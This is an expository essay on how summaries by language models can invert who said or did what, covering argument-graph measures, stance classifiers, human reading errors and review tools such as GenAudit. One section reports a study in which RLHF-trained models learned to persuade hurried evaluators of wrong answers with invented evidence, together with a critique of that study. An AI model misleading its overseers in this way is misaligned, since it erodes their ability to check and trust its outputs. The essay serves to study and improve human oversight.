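A summary can misrepresent a debate by leaving out most of one side, even if it correctly reports the positions it includes. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measure this for European Parliament debates. They represent a debate as a graph whose points are *provisions* (numbered paragraphs of the proposed resolution) and arguments from speeches. Links show which arguments support or attack a provision or another argument.

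Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and every argument from a speech with 0.2. Supporters raise a strength and attackers lower it. For a provision, the formula simplifies to

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*S* − *A*)

where *S* is the combined strength of its supporters and *A* that of its attackers. Several strengths *s₁*, *s₂*, … combine as 1 − (1 − *s₁*)(1 − *s₂*)…, so each new argument adds less than the one before. With two supporters and two attackers of 0.2 each, *S* and *A* are both 0.36, and the provision stays at 0.5. If a summary omits both attackers, the strength rises to 0.68, although every remaining sentence is true.

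Claude Haiku built the graphs by classifying pairs of statements as support, attack or neither. The researchers then compared two debates from 2006–2008 with summaries by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

| | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Provisions with the same balance as in the debate | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
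| Provisions within 0.1 of their strength in the debate | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

BERTScore, which compares wording by meaning, hardly distinguishes the summaries, but the other two rows do. In the second debate, one provision called for continuing a programme to improve regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary had five supporting arguments and six attacks, while Haiku's had three supporting arguments and one attack, so a reader of Haiku's would think that nearly everyone approved.

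The middle row of the table makes the summaries look worse than they are, because a provision counts as having the same balance only if it stays on the same side of 0.5. A move from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as a failure, even though both values describe an evenly divided debate. Many provisions were very close to 0.5 in the second debate, so the figures don't mean that the summaries reversed half or more of the provisions.

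The method may also exaggerate the gap in strength. In the debate graph, a speech argument can support or attack only earlier speech arguments, but in the summary graph any sentence can affect any other. Three supporters and one attacker at their starting strength would give 0.64, so the rest of Haiku's 0.89 must come from sentences that strengthen one another. Some of the links are also doubtful, such as the one that treats the claim that isolation is not an option for the EU as an argument for the regulation programme.

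Classifying the links is hard even for people. On a test set of 481 pairs, coders with expertise in EU politics agreed 76.6% of the time. Haiku's accuracy was 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 74%. Changing the starting strength of the speech arguments to 0.15 or 0.25 made little difference to the main results, but this doesn't correct misclassified links.

The main limit for detecting stance inversions is that Cunningham and colleagues don't yet match individual arguments between a debate and its summary. If the summary turned one opponent into a supporter and one equally strong supporter into an opponent, the errors would cancel out and the provision's strength would not change. The method measures the balance of a debate, so it still needs to be combined with a check of each speaker's position.

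*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) uses a simpler measure of one-sidedness. A model lists the facts and reasons in a court decision and labels each favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party. The measure is the share of favourable points that a summary of the decision includes minus the share of unfavourable ones. If a summary keeps eight of ten favourable points and three of ten unfavourable ones, it scores 0.5. Across 200 Swiss decisions, models asked to write as a lawyer for one side tended to include the points that helped that side, even when they were also asked for balance. A summary can select points this way without reversing the verdict, so it can do badly on this measure and still pass a stance check.

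### Stance labels that leave out the holder

A general *stance classifier* takes a text and a target, such as a proposal, and labels the text as for, against or neither. It is most useful when each text has one known author, as with speeches, letters or social media posts. A reviewer can run it on everything one politician said about a bill and on the summary's account of that politician, then read the passages where the labels differ. The classifier can also pick out the few relevant passages in a long transcript.

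News reports and summaries often contain several people's views in one passage, and a single label for the topic doesn't show who holds which view. "Reis blamed the Board, but Hale defended it" and "Hale blamed the Board, but Reis defended it" each contain one view for the Board and one against. A classifier that scores the whole passage has no basis for labeling them differently, although both people have changed sides.

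The remedy is to first separate the text by who holds each view, then name the holder in the question. "Does Hale accept that the Board ignored the warning?" has opposite answers in a faithful summary and an inverted one, but "Is this passage critical of the Board?" may have the same answer in both. Separating the text requires correct attribution, so any wrong-speaker errors carry over into this check.

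*AutoJourn*, a system that writes news articles from online discussions, keeps the two sides apart but does not record who is on them. Given a Reddit thread, it identifies topics and has GPT-4o write "Agree" and "Disagree" opinions on each. It then summarizes each side, merges the two summaries and expands the result into an article. Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026), in *AutoJourn*, report scores from Grammarly, a commercial grammar and style checker, for these summaries:

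| Summary | Grammarly score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Agree | 90.2 ± 4.2 |
| Disagree | 93.5 ± 3.0 |
| Both, one after the other | 88.1 ± 5.0 |
| Both, merged into one text | 85.7 ± 3.4 |

They warn that these Grammarly scores measure surface fluency and are no proxy for accurate content or for preserving each side's perspective. They also had GPT-4o judge faithfulness, coverage and how distinct the two sides were, but describe this only as a qualitative check. Even so, they conclude their evaluation by saying the system produces "stance-aware summaries". The Grammarly scores can't support that claim, because they would stay the same if the system swapped the labels and marked the opponents' summary "Agree" and the supporters' "Disagree".

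## What human readers miss and what helps them

People sometimes make mistakes about who did what, even in short, clear sentences. This also matters for automatic checks, because most rely on people to label the test data and decide what to do about each flag. Knowing the source helps, and anyone who had read the Reddit thread would notice if *AutoJourn* filed the supporters' opinions under "Disagree".

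### Misread passives and the Moses illusion

Fernanda Ferreira measured such mistakes in *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences* (2003). Participants heard a sentence, then named either who acted or who was acted upon. They were almost always right about active sentences, even odd ones such as "The man bit the dog". They were wrong roughly a quarter of the time on odd passives such as "The dog was bitten by the man". Passives also caused more errors than actives when the event was equally likely either way round, as when one person visits another.

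Ferreira concluded that listeners often treat the first person or thing named as the actor. Listeners had little trouble with sentences like "It was the man who bit the dog," which are rare in speech but name the actor first. Emura and Sugawara's small human sample suggested that general knowledge adds to the problem, especially under cognitive load.

Some of these errors may come from memory rather than understanding. Bader and Meng (*The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences Revisited*, 2018) found that German speakers made errors when naming the actor in a sentence but were much better at judging whether the same kind of sentence was plausible. The speakers had apparently understood the sentence and then lost track of the roles. Reviewers have the same difficulty because they must remember who did what in the source while reading the output.

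People also overlook wrong names that fit the topic. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked participants how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About 80% answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They had read the question aloud, so they hadn't skipped the name. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. It weakens when the wrong name has less in common with the right one.

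The wrong name in an inversion comes from the source, so it always fits the topic. The comparison with Erickson and Mattson's study isn't exact, because their participants relied on general knowledge, whereas a reviewer can look at the source.

### Three ways of reading 96 summaries

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people can judge whether a summary is faithful to a story when they also have the story. Three language models each summarized 32 amateur stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so a reader could get through both in a few minutes.

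The results depended heavily on who was reading. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while four freelancers from the hiring site Upwork passed 64%. A summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. According to the paper's text, the researchers found 45% of the summaries faithful, but according to its tables, they passed 53 (55%) and failed 43 (45%). The text may refer to a separate round of labelling. More likely, it gives the share of faulty summaries as the share of faithful ones, which would be an outcome inversion.

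The researchers then compared three more careful methods:

1. Three Upwork workers judged every sentence and gave a written reason for each one they rejected. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
2. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label. This took about ten hours.
3. GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three other Upwork workers responded to each suggestion in writing and then judged the summary.

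The first method rejected 35 summaries. Subbiah and colleagues classed 14 as easy because all three workers had rejected the same sentence. They classed the other 21 as hard. The experts and the model-assisted workers each caught 13 of the 14 easy cases. Of the hard cases, the experts caught 11 (52%) and the model-assisted workers caught 16 (76%).

Those percentages cover only the errors that the first group found. The researchers therefore reviewed the model-assisted labels, removed false alarms, and merged all three sets of labels. The merged set has 60 faulty summaries, 40 of which count as hard because at least one method missed them.

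| Method | Faulty summaries caught (of 60) | Hard cases caught (of 40) | Faithful summaries failed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Experts | 43 | 23 | 0 |
| Model-assisted | 50 | 30 | 15 |

The two zeros don't prove that those methods never raise false alarms, because the researchers accepted every error found with them. The 15 false alarms in the last row show that GPT-4's suggestions also misled people. In one story, Margaret Scott curses the narrator's father, and the narrator suffers for it. A summary called the narrator a victim of the curse, and GPT-4 objected because the curse was aimed at her father. The workers accepted the objection, although the narrator says the curse condemned her "to this life".

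Two of the real errors concern who did or said something. In one story, Margot gathers up some AirTags (small tracking devices), and the narrator, Jane, throws them out of a car window. In the summary, Jane forces Margot to throw them. In the other story, a man turns a woman down by saying he is devoted to his husband, and the husband adds, "Get lost, Karen." In the summary, the man who turned her down calls her a Karen.

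The first error is a wrong participant rather than a full role inversion, because Margot takes Jane's place but Jane doesn't take Margot's. The second is a claimant inversion. The experts missed both errors. Only the sentence-by-sentence workers caught the AirTags error, and only the model-assisted workers caught the one about the husband.

Easy errors mostly concerned the main events of a story, while hard ones were often small details or slight changes of meaning, such as a wrong pronoun. Many inversions change only a name or a verb, so they are probably hard cases too. By the first group's labels, the three older models produced 9 easy cases and 6 hard ones, while the three newer models produced 5 easy and 15 hard.

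### Agreement without accuracy

The workers who judged the summaries sentence by sentence passed 25 of the 60 faulty ones, even though they agreed with one another almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85). Researchers normally treat labels with such high agreement as correct.

Kappa measures only whether people give the same answer. Suppose 15 of 100 sentences contain an error, and three readers all flag the same five of those and nothing else. Their kappa is 1, but their recall is 33%. Readers are likely to overlook the same errors when the false sentences read well and fit the story, so fluent inversions can produce high agreement on the wrong label.

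The experts' kappa was only 0.27 and the model-assisted workers' was 0.23, although both groups found more errors. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups judged whole summaries, on which people tend to agree less. All three experts initially agreed on the label for just 46% of the summaries. Their disagreements were useful because each one led them to recheck the story.

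### Arguments that persuade readers in a hurry

A wrong answer can be harder to reject when it comes with a good argument. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes this problem worse. In this training, a *reward model* learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

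Their main test used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A small model, Llama 2 7B, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork and gave them three minutes with the passage and the model's argument to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so the readers could only search it.

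The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output. The first two rows are for QuALITY, one with a reward model trained for that task and one with a reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The last row comes from a second test, in which ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program.

| Test | Before training | After training |
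|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The often-quoted increase of 24.1% comes from the first row and is a difference in percentage points. The models became hardly any more accurate. Evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards they were more consistent, and readers found the model's invented evidence more convincing.

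The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the experiment's code and found that it cut every story to 482 tokens during training. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the language model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

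They then corrected the setup for this one case by giving both models the full story, switching to a language model that could take in longer texts, and having it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original setup had stayed near 50%. They could no longer reproduce the pattern in which the reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, even when they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, so the missing text wasn't the only cause.

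Wen's team replied that cutting long inputs is common practice, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it. Their paper mentions neither choice and presents the training as standard.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they did not test their corrections on the task-specific reward model or the programming task. Their critique concerns how the model came to write misleading arguments. It does not challenge the finding that hurried readers, with the passage in front of them, accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. It is unclear how often a properly trained model would write such arguments. The original study also doesn't separate inversions from other wrong answers.

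### When the reviewer is also a witness

Someone who attended a meeting or saw an accident can compare a summary with what they remember, but reading the summary can change that memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, later gave them an accurate or misleading summary, and then tested their memory of the video.

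SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a 25-second animated clip with either a stop sign or a yield sign at a junction. One to two days later, they read a summary and answered 12 questions with two options each. The researchers had edited some of the summaries to name the wrong sign. Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% identified the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Participants correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or night, which was the same in both clips, 96.6% of the time.

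Both groups had read a summary, so the 39-point gap combines any help from the accurate version with harm from the false one. The 44.8% also doesn't prove that most people adopted the false sign. If half of the 328 participants analyzed read each version, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the result is compatible with pure guessing. Whether they guessed or adopted the false sign, many participants who read the misleading summary were unable to correct it.

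The altered detail was a road sign, so the experiment doesn't show whether a summary could make a witness swap two people's roles. It also doesn't measure the effect of errors models make on their own. In a separate part of the study, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 left out the collision.

Warning people may not help much. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), adds that the effect was no smaller when participants knew that AI had written the summary or when they trusted AI less. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI summaries shown alongside user reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it that way.

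In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards with 432 participants, who read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers write that two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection.

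Anyone who wants a witness to check a summary should therefore record the witness's own account first. For the meeting where the software credited Rosa's remark to Sara, the reviewer should ask "Who brought up overfitting?" before showing anyone the summary, and should avoid asking "Did Sara bring up overfitting?" because that supplies the false name.

### Reading one sentence at a time

Judging a summary sentence by sentence forces the reader to decide about every line, but it may not catch more errors. In *STORYSUMM*, the four Upwork workers who judged whole summaries passed 64% of them, and the three who judged individual sentences passed almost exactly the same share. The comparison is rough because the rules for combining their votes differed, but it gives no sign of a large gain.

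The clearer benefit of sentence-by-sentence checking is that readers give a location and a reason for each sentence they reject, which makes their findings easy to combine. The sentence-by-sentence workers caught 35 of the 60 faulty summaries and the experts caught 43, but together they caught 54. The model-assisted workers caught the remaining six. Adding a second reader who works differently can therefore help more than having the first reader slow down. The cost was modest, at $100 per worker for all 96 summaries, or about $3 per summary for three workers.

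The reader still needs to see the whole summary, because the meaning of a phrase such as "this witness" depends on the sentence before it. Ferreira's results also suggest rewriting any passive sentence as an active one before comparing it. If both texts then read "The Board sued Norvik", the reader no longer has to remember that the party named first in the passive version is the one being sued. Nobody has measured how much this helps reviewers.

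### Highlighted evidence

A program can save the reader some searching by showing which source sentences are relevant to each line of the output. *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that displays the source and the output side by side, highlights the relevant source sentences, marks words that the source doesn't support and proposes corrections.

The researchers tested the tool with people who had three minutes to find the errors a language model had inserted into a summary of a BBC article. They kept the four of 23 candidates who did best in a trial, and these four checked 96 summaries, half with the tool's help.

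| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words found | 62.2% | 79.4% |
| Wrong words missed | 37.8% | 20.6% |

The tool cut the share of missed errors by almost half, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.02). But four hand-picked readers can't show how much a typical non-expert overseer would gain, and the gain on real errors may differ. The readers saw highlighted evidence and proposed corrections together, so the study can't separate their effects. It doesn't report how many correct words the readers marked as wrong, or how many of the errors were inversions.

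The tool found evidence more reliably than it marked errors. In a separate evaluation, people checked its output on real summaries by eight language models. It found 91% of the relevant source sentences, and the highlighted sentences were enough to judge 86% of the summary sentences. But it marked only about 40% of the wrong words, from 55% in news summaries to 23% in summaries of Reddit posts. When it did mark a word, it was right 95% of the time.

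A reader who sees that nearly every mark is right may start to trust the unmarked text, which still contains most of the errors. At the measured rates, 10,000 words of summary would contain about 397 wrong words. The tool would mark 160 of these, along with eight correct words. The other 237 would be among the 9,832 unmarked words, an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 4.0% before the check.

Krishna and colleagues could raise the tool's recall from about 40% to 60% by making it propose more changes, but the share of its marks that were right then fell from 95% to 40%.

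Highlighted evidence can also mislead readers when the same model writes the text and picks the quotes. Wen and colleagues found that their models sometimes supported a wrong answer with selected fragments of the passage, which made the answer harder to judge even for evaluators who looked up the fragments. It is safer to have a different system choose the evidence and to read the sentences on either side of each highlight.

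### Flags and the lines without them

A reader may see a model's verdict on each sentence instead of evidence, and then make the final decision, as Lee and colleagues' workers did for *UniSumEval*. Those workers overruled some of the model's flags, but nearly all the wrong labels that Min and colleagues found in their sample matched the model's verdict. This could happen if workers reject a model's obvious mistakes but accept plausible ones, such as missed inversions.

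Min and colleagues showed their workers arguments for and against, which gave them no default verdict to accept. The list of suspected errors in *STORYSUMM* favored rejecting the summary, since GPT-4 always generated arguments that something was wrong. That helps to explain why the workers who saw the list caught the most faulty summaries but also rejected 15 faithful ones.

How much flags help depends on what the reader does with the unflagged text. As an invented example, suppose a checker flags 70% of inversions and a reader working alone would catch 60%. Assume also that the reader accepts every correct flag and that the two make their mistakes independently.

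| How the reader treats unflagged lines | Inversions caught |
|---|---|
| As carefully as before | 88% |
| Half as carefully, catching 30% of what remains | 79% |
| Skips them | 70% |

Checking only the flagged lines raises a reader's detection rate by 10 points over reading without flags, but carefully reading the unflagged lines too would raise it by another 18. Inversions are rare in ordinary text, so most unflagged lines are correct, and a reader who keeps finding nothing in them has little reason to stay alert.

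One solution is to hide the checker's flags until the reader has gone through the text and recorded a verdict on each sentence. The reader can then add errors to their own list, but to remove one they have to quote the source passage that shows it isn't an error. This takes longer than reading only what the checker flagged, so it makes most sense for texts in which an inversion would do serious harm.

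Whoever runs the review can also plant a few known inversions in unflagged lines, as Pagnoni and colleagues planted errors to test their workers. A reader who misses most of them is probably relying too heavily on the flags. The planted inversions must be removed before publication.

### Writing down the source's version first

A human reader can also use the order suggested for model judges, writing down who did what to whom, who said what and how things turned out before opening the output. For the Harbour Board case, the output might be:

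> Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board over a spill and won. Norvik's engineer, Ana Reis, testified that the Board had ignored her warning about a valve. The Board's inspector, Tom Hale, disputed her testimony. The judge ordered the Board to pay Norvik's costs.

The reader fills in the middle column before seeing this text and the last column afterwards.

| Question | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
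| Who sued whom? | The Board sued Norvik. | Norvik sued the Board. |
| Who said that the Board ignored a warning? | Reis | Reis |
| Did Hale accept that? | No | No |
| Who won? | Norvik | Norvik |
| Who pays the costs? | The Board | The Board |

The output is internally consistent and gets the winner, the costs, the claimant and Hale's position right. The role inversion is visible only in the first row.

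This order should help because the reader searches the source before any argument has suggested what to find, and the written answers stay fixed while the reader works through a fluent text. Filling in a name also makes the reader decide who has the role. A reader who only asks whether a sentence sounds right may overlook the role, as people overlook the wrong name in the Moses question. Fixed notes made Tapwal and colleagues' model judges steadier, though not necessarily more accurate.

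No study covered here measured the gain for people, but a team can measure it with its own documents. Each reader gets some texts with the form and some without, has the same total time for both, and never sees the same document twice. The texts should include known inversions, along with correct passives and paraphrases so that the team can count false alarms. The team needs about 110 inversions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one with GenAudit, from 62% to 79%. It needs more if a few readers do all the checking, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar.

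Filling in the form takes time, and a long report may contain hundreds of relations. Readers can limit it to the statements that someone is likely to act on, such as a verdict, a vote, an accusation or the main result of a trial. They should choose these statements from the source, because if they choose from the output, they will already have read its account of who did what.
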